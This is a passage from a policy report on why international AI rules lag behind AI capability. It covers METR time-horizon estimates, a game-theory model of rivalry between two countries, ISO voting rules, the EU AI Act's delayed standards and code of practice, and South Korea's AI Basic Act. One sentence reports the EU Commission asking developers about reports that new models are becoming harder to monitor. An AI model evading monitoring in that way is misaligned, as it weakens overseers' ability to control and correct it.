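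Errors in the task-length estimates affect the calculation far less than errors in the doubling time. METR says its choice of tasks often makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and finds that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A factor of two is one doubling, so it shifts the date on which AI reaches a given task length by four to seven months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven reduces growth over three years from 512-fold to 35-fold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, which appears in the data even though the estimates do not use release dates.

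The pace also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons for tasks that require an AI to see and operate a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning and finds that their horizons double every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. At those rates, horizons would grow by a factor of 7 to 22 over 36 months.

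A committee that writes a fixed level of ability into its first draft should therefore expect frontier AI to exceed that level before the final vote, whichever doubling time is right. Standards for how a company is run, such as ISO/IEC 42001, go out of date more slowly, because a duty to name a responsible manager does not depend on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### No agreed measure of dangerous abilities

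METR measures AI's software work, but governments have no comparable number that they all accept for the abilities they fear most. If a treaty barred the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they chose different novices, tasks or time limits, or because only one switched off the model's safeguards. The developer would prefer test conditions that allowed the model's release, and a rival government might prefer conditions that barred it.

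The model may also change after the test, because outside developers can train it further once it is released (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, 2025). The skill of large language models at writing code surprised the companies that built them.

Researchers have few shared practices for measuring AI agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) compares about fifteen well-known tests of AI agents and finds that only one, GAIA, gives clear human completion times for each level of difficulty. Three of the most widely used tests give none, so nobody can convert their scores into a time horizon comparable to METR's.

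Agreement is hard even for harms that researchers have studied longer, such as discrimination by a program that ranks job applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified and 25 of 100 from another, and the program selects exactly those 75. It passes a test called equalised odds, which compares error rates, because it makes no errors about either group. The usual American check for disparate impact requires each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The program fails this check because the second group's rate is half the first's. No definition of fairness suits every case, so Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that every developer report at least one overall measure and one that compares groups, and explain the choice.

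### What developers keep to themselves

The people who know most about a new model work for the company that built it. Rule-writers usually learn what it can do at release or later, and a company has little reason to volunteer a finding that could lead to a stricter rule. The Hiroshima reports and the Seoul frameworks contain only what developers choose to disclose.

The same shortage of knowledge affects standards. In an ISO/IEC committee with 17 or more participating members, a new project needs experts from at least five of them, but few countries have a frontier developer. The committee can ask permission to go ahead with experts from fewer members if only a very small number have the knowledge. A standard written this way would rely on experts from the one or two countries whose companies would have to follow it.

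Independent testers also keep some of their material secret. METR says only about 15% of its tasks are public. Publishing the rest would let developers train their models on them, but while METR withholds them, a foreign regulator cannot repeat the whole test. Countries would face the same choice with any test of AI models they agreed on.

A duty to disclose would help, but companies cannot disclose what they do not know. The first *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by Kerry and colleagues, found that developers still understand little about how their general-purpose models operate.

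### Rivalry as a two-country game

Governments that fear falling behind resist rules that bind only themselves. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) writes in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, that many people in the field oppose "tying our hands" while other powers use AI without restriction. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among allies and only limited cooperation between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN, because both countries treat AI as a matter of national security. The two countries supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI and agreed in September 2026 to hold talks, but neither has promised the other to limit its developers.

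A simple game shows when the worry about tied hands is justified. Countries A and B each choose between caution, which means holding back a new model until tests are complete, and speed. Their payoffs depend on three quantities:

- *L* is the value of the lead that a fast country gains over a cautious one. The cautious country loses the same amount.
- *h* is the harm that a fast country can expect its untested model to do at home.
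- *s* is the harm that the same model can be expected to do in the other country.

If both are cautious, each gets 0. If only A is fast, A gets L − h and B gets −L − s. If both are fast, neither gains a lead and each gets −h − s. The table shows the payoffs for L = 3, h = 1 and s = 2, with A's first in each cell.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **A is fast** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

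A gains two points by choosing speed, whatever B does. If B is cautious, A gets 2 instead of 0, and if B is fast, A gets −3 instead of −5. B is in the same position, so both choose speed and end at −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both were cautious.

Caution can be the better choice even for a country acting alone. Speed scores L − h more than caution for each country, whatever the other does, so caution is better when the harm at home (h) exceeds the value of the lead (L). If h rises to 4 and the other numbers stay the same, A scores one point lower with speed than with caution in either column. AI in hospitals is a plausible example, since most of the victims would be the country's own patients and a few months' delay would give up little. A country that uses foreign models and builds none also has little lead to lose, but however careful it is, it will still suffer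 harm from models that other countries release too early.

Neither country counts this harm to the other, *s*, in L − h, so they need an agreement to avoid it. Suppose they sign a treaty of caution with a penalty *P* for breaking it, and inspectors detect a breach with probability *q*. A country that cheats while the other keeps its word now gets L − h − qP, so both keep the treaty if qP is greater than L − h. With the numbers in the table and a penalty of 5, inspectors have to catch more than two breaches in five. In this game, the treaty changes nothing if there is no inspection (*q* = 0) or no penalty (*P* = 0).

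If A breaches the treaty, B can penalise it without a court by abandoning its own caution as soon as it detects the breach. Compared with keeping the treaty, A then gains two points in each round before detection and loses three in each round after it. Slow detection therefore favours cheating, especially if a short lead in AI could become permanent.

The model leaves out a great deal, and nobody knows *L* or *h* for frontier AI, so governments act on their own estimates. An official who thinks the risk at home is small will choose speed even if the true *h* exceeds *L*. This is one way the lack of agreed tests makes the rivalry worse. Companies face a similar choice, as Anthropic's 2026 decision to weaken its pledge to pause development suggests.

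### When one member can block

Consensus means different things in different forums. ISO and IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group with a stake in the matter. The committee's leaders judge whether it exists, and under the rules sustained opposition is not a veto. The draft then goes to a formal vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO counts votes from countries that took no part in the drafting toward that second total. If 30 participating members and 10 others vote, the draft needs at least 20 votes in favour from the 30, and it fails if 11 of the 40 vote against.

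One country cannot defeat a standard alone, but it may be able to delay it past its deadline. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security warns that national bodies could raise side issues until a standard they dislike is dropped under the new deadline. The writer calls this opinion "somewhat cynical", and the deadline is so recent that it is not yet clear whether anyone will try this.

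In some arms control forums, a single country can block an agreement. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva needs the consent of all 65 members, and Pakistan has held up its negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons since 2009. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also decide by consensus. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 but had not agreed on a binding text by the end of 2025.

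Civilian AI agreements mostly avoid the veto by letting governments stay out, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. This leaves them with fewer members or, as in New Delhi, a weaker text. ICAO has a better procedure because it treats a state's silence as consent to an amendment, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The veto therefore explains less of the lag in civilian AI rules than the other four causes do.

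### The case for waiting

Some of the lag may be useful, because a committee that writes a standard before anyone knows what works has to guess, and can fix the wrong practice. Companies then spend money to comply, auditors learn to check the standard and regulators cite it. Firms that have paid to comply have a reason to oppose a better one. Wasi and colleagues, who favour standards, warn that incumbents can capture them and tie them to their own tools, at a cost that smaller firms cannot absorb. ISO's new deadline may add to the risk of fixing the wrong practice, since ISO27001security expects less mature texts when committees run out of time to resolve comments.

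METR's measure is a good test of this argument, and a committee would have been right to wait before writing the measure into a standard. If it had done so in March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, the standard would have fixed a set of 170 tasks that METR expanded ten months later. It would also have relied on a scale whose steps Nguyen and Fithian have since found to be unequal. By May 2026, the best models had reached the top of the range that METR can measure reliably.

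The argument for waiting is much weaker for incident notification. A duty to report accidents does not depend on which test is best, and governments that wait go without reports that could help them decide what to test for. Standards bodies can also publish provisionally. ISO/IEC let a committee issue a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard, while a subject is still developing. According to ISO, from May 2027 committees will also set a date for each published standard by which they must confirm, revise or withdraw it, replacing the current review cycle.

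Wasi and colleagues propose attaching a machine-readable label to every AI system, with figures for fairness, energy use and the origin of the data. Countries could keep their own limits while reading the same label, and numbered versions would allow the format to change. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread without a treaty because the American government required it from its suppliers. The label would make reports comparable, but it would not measure dangerous abilities, the area where a committee is most likely to guess wrong.

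### The case for a network

Kerry and colleagues defend the present patchwork of overlapping bodies and consider a central one premature. In their view, AI changes too fast and touches too many fields for any single government or organisation to manage. Several bodies can try different approaches at once, so if one fails, the others carry on. Allies can also agree on more among themselves than they could in a body that includes their rivals. Kerry and colleagues compare this arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on loosely connected organisations for its technical rules. They concede that the internet has amplified harmful information and that engineers had to add security to it afterwards.

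Safety institutes from several countries have tested models together without a treaty, which supports the case for cooperation in small groups. Few states have the staff and equipment to test frontier models, so a small group is likely to work faster than 193 governments.

However, redundancy helps only if several bodies perform the same function, and no body yet provides agreed tests or cross-border notification. The paper also overstates the network's reach. It said in February 2025 that the Council of Europe's 46 member states and 36 others had signed the Council's treaty, but the treaty had only 21 signatories in June 2026.

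The number of agreements needed is another difficulty. Metcalfe's law holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members, and the number of agreements grows in the same way if each pair of countries has to make its own. The 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed would need 276 agreements (24 × 23 ÷ 2) to recognise one another's test certificates, or a single treaty with 24 ratifications. Wasi and colleagues argue that until countries have one or the other, the fragmentation acts as a trade barrier that favours large companies over small ones.

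In aviation, national authorities make their own agreements with one another within ICAO's common rules. Countries could divide the work on AI risk in a similar way. A handful of institutes could develop the tests, but accident notification needs the widest membership, because warnings have to reach countries that have no institute and belong to no alliance.

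## The European Union: a law in force before its technical standards

The European Union passed a general AI law, the AI Act, before countries had agreed on tests for AI. It asked European standards bodies to work out the technical details while legislators were still negotiating the text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first of its standards gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, and the others are still drafts. In July 2026, days before the strictest duties were due to apply, the EU postponed them.

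Those duties apply to high-risk AI, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI used as a safety component in a product they cover, such as a medical device or a lift, is usually high-risk too. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, give customers usable instructions and allow human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, for which the Act sets no figures.

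### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by having legislators write the essential requirements and European standards bodies supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the procedure for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the requirements needing standards. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. It replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final law.
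2. A committee drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they neither vote nor draft.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote on it and anyone may comment.
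4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. If they approve it, CEN-CENELEC publishes it as a European standard, with "EN" in front of its number. Drafts at the enquiry stage carry "prEN".
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. The tests must be reproducible, for instance, and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

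Citing a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers unless they can prove otherwise. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption is limited to those matches. Companies may still show compliance without following the standard. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

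The EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Drafts and minutes remain confidential. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. The Commission replied that it had no official figures, because its officials can see which national body appointed an expert but not who employs the expert. It pointed to a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey is weak evidence, since an "independent" may be a consultant with technology companies as clients, and the complaint had asked for those clients'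 names. In late November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

JTC 21 could not simply adopt the existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management. The EU prefers international standards where they fit, and agreements between CEN and ISO allow the Europeans to adopt them whole. But the Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ on what "risk" means and on what a management system is for. An ISO management system helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, while the Act aims to prevent harm to other people. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has to redo some of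 the work for the European market.

The Europeans still adopt other international texts. China's market regulator announced on 24 November 2026 that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality whose drafting China led, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. Even if the regulator is right, adoption alone gives companies no presumption of conformity, because that requires citation of the standard.

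### The missed deadlines

The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
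| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025, which they also miss |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the end of 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, a package that includes a delay to the high-risk duties |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
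| 27 July 2026 | The AI part of the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The original start date for duties on Annex III systems passes |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in Annex I products |

The new dates give providers of Annex III systems 16 extra months and makers of Annex I products 12.

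The drafts had problems well before the first deadline. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that experts struggled to agree even on which new standards to write and what each should cover. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Two months were not enough to fix these problems, and the June extension, which allowed about two more, was hardly realistic.

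adamleonsmith, a newsletter on AI standards, blames the size and variety of the committee, the limited resources of the standards bodies and a request for standards in areas with no established practice. The last reason is the most interesting one. A committee can usually write down what good engineers already do. For some of the Act's requirements, JTC 21 had to decide what good practice should be, and to do it faster than ISO normally allows for an ordinary standard.

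In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then make final comments before public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

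With this shortcut, a company could spend money following a standard with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out, then have to adapt when the corrected version appears. The presumption of conformity would hold in the meantime, so the risk falls mainly on the people the standard is meant to protect.

### The standards still in draft

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas. EN 18286, which covers one of them, came 41 months after the original request. For the others, the table gives expected publication dates from the catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, or the common target from October 2025 where no separate date appears.

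| Area | Article of the Act | Stage | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Cited | Published July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Record-keeping through logs (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Enquiry since 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 | End of 2026 |
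| Quality and governance of data | 10 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Transparency towards users | 13 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development | End of 2026 |

The common target already looks doubtful. The cybersecurity draft reached public enquiry eight months late and the logging draft more than 15 months late, and both are expected to be published in 2027.

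A published standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it. The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would gain legal effect in mid-April 2027 and the logging standard on about 1 September, three months before the duties start. Companies can prepare from the drafts, but after a further three-month delay the logging duty would start without a cited standard. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards.

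The drafts also depend on one another, so one late text can hold up companies that have the rest. A provider who wants to follow the logging draft also needs the quality-management standard, the risk-management draft and an international standard on logging. The risk-management draft refers back to the logging draft, but by an older title that also covered transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 version of the logging draft covers only logs, so the committee has apparently moved the other two subjects elsewhere.

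### What a seller of credit scores must show

Suppose a software firm sells banks a system that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. Creditworthiness assessment is on the Annex III list, so the duties begin on 2 December 2027. The firm assesses its own system, without an outside body. It writes the technical documentation, signs a declaration of compliance, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A national authority may later ask for the evidence, and a breach can cost the firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

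Quality management is the easy part for the firm. Article 17 requires written procedures for many things, including design, testing, data handling and monitoring after sale. With EN 18286, the firm can show that its procedures follow the clauses the annex matches to Article 17. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the presumption of conformity covers that article. An authority that doubts the firm has to find where it departed from the standard or why its procedures fall short anyway. Without a cited standard, the firm would have to argue from the wording of the Act that its procedures were good enough, and the authority could simply disagree.

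Accuracy is harder, because no cited standard covers it yet. Suppose the firm tests its system on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted. The system flags 800 people as bad risks, and 300 of them defaulted. It judged 9,300 people correctly, so it is 93% accurate. A system that approved everyone would be useless to a bank, but it would have judged 9,500 people correctly and been 95% accurate.

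The firm therefore has to choose another measure. It could report the share of defaulters the system caught (300 of 500, or 60%), which matters to the bank, or the share of people who repaid but would have been turned away (500 of 9,500, or 5.3%), which matters to applicants. If the firm moves the cut-off to catch more defaulters, it will normally turn away more good payers too. The Act does not rank these measures or set an acceptable level for either, so the firm must justify its choice of measure and level in its documentation. Authorities in two member states could read the same file and reach different conclusions.

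A cited standard on accuracy would narrow this argument, but the drafts suggest the argument would continue. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and lets them choose the levels. A firm that sells credit scores would set its own limit, unlike an aircraft maker, and the authority would check that it followed a proper process.

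Some draft clauses are more specific. Under the logging draft, the provider must consider whether any harm the system might cause is irreversible and, if so, keep logs until someone could have identified and traced the harm. An applicant may discover only years later that a bank refused people like her more often than others, so a provider that took the clause seriously would keep its logs for years.

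Before using the system, the banks must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and notify the authority of the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted a template for this and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

The delay also lets the firm put off all of this. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 unless the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. A launch in November 2027 is therefore much cheaper than one in January 2028. Lenders retrain credit models as the economy changes, so how long the advantage lasts depends on what authorities count as a significant change.

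The lack of standards costs providers of some other products more. If a provider of remote biometric identification has no harmonised standard to apply, it must pay an outside body to assess the system. Makers of radio equipment had the same problem with EU cybersecurity rules, according to adamleonsmith, and nearly all of them had to plan for outside assessment until the standards gained legal effect in 2025.

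### The code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, fall under a separate chapter of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

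By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these duties. A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, takes the place of standards. Independent experts wrote it over about ten months, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, signatories promise to write a safety framework, set in advance the level of risk they will accept, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and give a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.

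Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, including the companies' freedom to set their own thresholds, but a regulator now receives the documentation. Most large American developers signed, as did France's Mistral AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

The code was quick to write because it did not need approval from national standards bodies, but it is legally weaker than a harmonised standard. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission presents it as comparable to a harmonised standard. However, the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. If the Commission doubts a signatory's compliance, the company still has to show that it meets the Act.

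The Commission could not punish anyone under this chapter for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. The EU has therefore gone further on verification than governments have gone jointly. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's reach to certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

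The Commission has begun to use these powers. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's summary of a report in Rapporteur. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil-society groups then urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their computing use and test results. Verification is the code's weak point, because the right to test a model is of little use to an office that lacks the staff and equipment to do it.

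### Did missing standards cause the delay?

Legislators adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because, according to its second recital, delays in standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Critics see it as a concession to industry and to worries about European competitiveness.

The official account fits the dates. CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the delay, and on 2 August 2026 companies had no cited standard to follow. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the Commission's original proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest possible start. The EU had already put off its cybersecurity rules for radio equipment by a year, to August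 2025, because the standards were late, and hardly anyone saw that as a matter of global competition.

The case that industry pressure contributed to the delay starts in July 2025, when more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused within days, but four months later it proposed a similar delay. CEN and CENELEC had missed the August deadline in between, but demands for relief had also grown. By October the late standards were adding to calls to pause the high-risk duties, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025). By then the US government was also pressing the EU over its digital rules.

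The contents of the Omnibus are better evidence than the order of events. It belongs to a wider simplification package that would also amend EU law on data protection and cybersecurity, where AI standards are not the issue. Late standards cannot explain why the Omnibus softens the duty to train staff in AI, narrows the definition of a safety component, extends relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones and moves machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The European Commission described its aim as "innovation-friendly implementation". But legislators also added bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and strengthened the AI Office, neither of which an industry lobby would have asked for.

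The Act's duties can apply without technical standards, so the missing standards did not force a postponement. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025 without standards, because the Commission had arranged for a code of practice. It could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, although a stopgap covering hiring, credit, policing and medical devices would have been much harder to write than one for a few dozen model developers.

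The late standards therefore explain why a delay was possible and why it came when it did. Had they been ready in April 2025, the Commission would have had little to justify moving the dates, and its July refusal to industry would probably have stood. Concern about competitiveness better explains why the EU postponed the duties instead of writing a stopgap, and why so many unrelated changes came with the new dates. Neither explanation deals much with the national authorities, without which some countries would have had nobody to enforce the duties even if every standard had been in place.

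The months before December 2027 will be a better test than the record so far of whether missing standards are the real reason for postponement. If the remaining standards arrive in time and companies still win another postponement, the lack of standards will have been a pretext. The firm that sells credit scores will have to defend its 5.3% figure without a standard if the standards are late again and the duties start anyway.

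## South Korea: a national law with a grace period

South Korea's general AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties begin. The Korean government had no more technical standards to rely on than the EU, which postponed those duties. South Korea kept to its schedule but promised not to fine companies for at least a year.

The National Assembly passed the law, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024. The title of The Asia Business Daily's report, *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, quotes Yoo Sang-im, then the science minister, on the vote. He was right in practice, because legislators had left many of the details companies needed to be settled in later rules.

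### Why the government wanted to be early

Ten days before the law took effect, *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials hoped an early law would let the country influence international rules while the US Congress was deadlocked and the EU was revising its own law. They also wanted South Korea to rank beside the United States and China in AI, and argued that clear rules would spare companies penalties and shutdowns later. Lim Mun-yeong of the presidential council on AI strategy said that further delay would hurt the country's competitiveness. An anonymous law professor in Seoul called the effort "a policy race for headlines".

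The officials' first and last aims are in tension. A country that moves early to shape international rules has few to copy, so it can offer its companies less clarity than a country that waits.

The ministry also called the Act's safety duties for the most capable models a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). They were the first set by an individual country, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge, was more modest, telling reporters that the law had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

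Most of the Act promotes AI. Only six of the 46 articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Articles 31 to 36, cover what companies must do. The rest deal largely with research, data centres, training, support for start-ups and the bodies that run AI policy.

### Three sets of duties

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act, and companies have to read four kinds of document to understand their duties. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the Act creates the duties, a presidential decree makes them more precise, ministry notices explain how to comply, and guidelines add examples and checklists. The guidelines are not binding, but they contain many of the answers that companies look for.

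Under the Act, a company that builds and supplies AI is a developer, and one that uses a developer's AI to offer a product or service is an operator. A company can be both. The customers who receive the product are users, and the Act places no duties on them.

| Duties | What they cover | Who must act | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Listed uses that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights | Developers and operators | Plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users; human supervision; records kept for five years |
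| High-performance AI | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet two other conditions | Developers | Risk management, incident reports, documents filed with the ministry |
| Transparency | Generative AI and, for advance notice, high-impact AI | Operators | Advance notice to users, labels on generated content |

The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, in CSET's English translation, lists ten high-impact areas. They include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, government decisions about the public, the assessment of schoolchildren, and judgements about individuals, such as in hiring and lending. The list covers biometric analysis only when police or prosecutors use it in criminal investigations or arrests.

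A system in one of these areas is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect people. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that, under the guidelines for judging this, a system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority examines its output and makes the final decision. If the review is only a formality, the system probably falls inside it. Other criteria apply in some fields, and for medical devices, whether a device qualifies depends on an existing classification.

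A high-performance model must have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, represent the state of the art and be capable of widespread, significant effects. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, makes clear that the computing threshold is a total for the whole training run, although Eichen gives it as operations per second. A cluster sustaining 10¹⁹ operations per second would reach that total in about 116 days and would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in under 12 days.

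Developers of such models must assess the risks, update the assessment every quarter and assign this work to people independent of the development and marketing teams. If a serious incident occurs, they must report it to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, send a first account of their response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15 days.

According to Jie, the ministry believed in January 2026 that no existing model anywhere met the conditions for high-performance AI and that no domestic service was high-impact. If so, two of the three sets of duties applied to no Korean company on the day they took effect.

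The transparency rules affected companies immediately. Operators must tell users beforehand that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and they must label generated content. For most content, they can use either a mark that people notice or one that only machines read, such as metadata. If they use a machine-readable mark, they must also tell the user at least once in plain words. Deepfakes, meaning generated images, sound or video that people could mistake for real, always need a notice that people can perceive. A deepfake video must show a logo throughout, although the rules are looser for artistic works.

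### Foreign companies and fines

A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if any one of four conditions applies:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, or about $662 million at the rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, about $6.6 million.
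- An average of at least one million people in South Korea used its AI each day over the last three months of the year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can be fined for not telling users in advance about AI, not appointing a representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a company that neglects its high-impact duties first receives an order and is fined only if it ignores the order. Shin & Kim describe the same procedure for missing labels.

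For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. Under the EU's 3% ceiling for breaches of high-risk duties, the same company could owe 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. Cooley also mentions the ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety, which should worry a large company more than the fine.

### A start-up that ranks job applicants

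Suppose a small company in Seoul uses a language model it rents from an American developer to build a program that ranks job applicants, then sells the program to Korean employers.

The start-up did not train the model, but the guidelines treat it as a developer as well as an operator because it built a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. It must therefore perform both sets of duties. A developer has to document the system's architecture and training data, and the start-up may have seen neither. Operators can normally adopt the original developer's safety measures if they have not materially changed the system. The start-up probably has changed it, and the American company, which sold a model for general use, may have no safety measures for hiring.

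Whether the program is high-impact depends largely on how employers use it. If an employer receives 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the 50 that the program ranks highest, then hires five people, the recruiter has made a decision about those 50 applicants, but the other 950 are rejected on the ranking alone. The start-up could call this a human decision with AI assistance, while a rejected applicant could reasonably call it an automated refusal. The start-up must decide whether the program is high-impact and record its answer before launch, when it cannot know how carefully recruiters will read the applications. The employer controls that, but appears to be a user in the Act's sense and so has no duties.

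The start-up can ask the ministry to confirm the program's status, but the answer is administrative guidance that does not bind a court.

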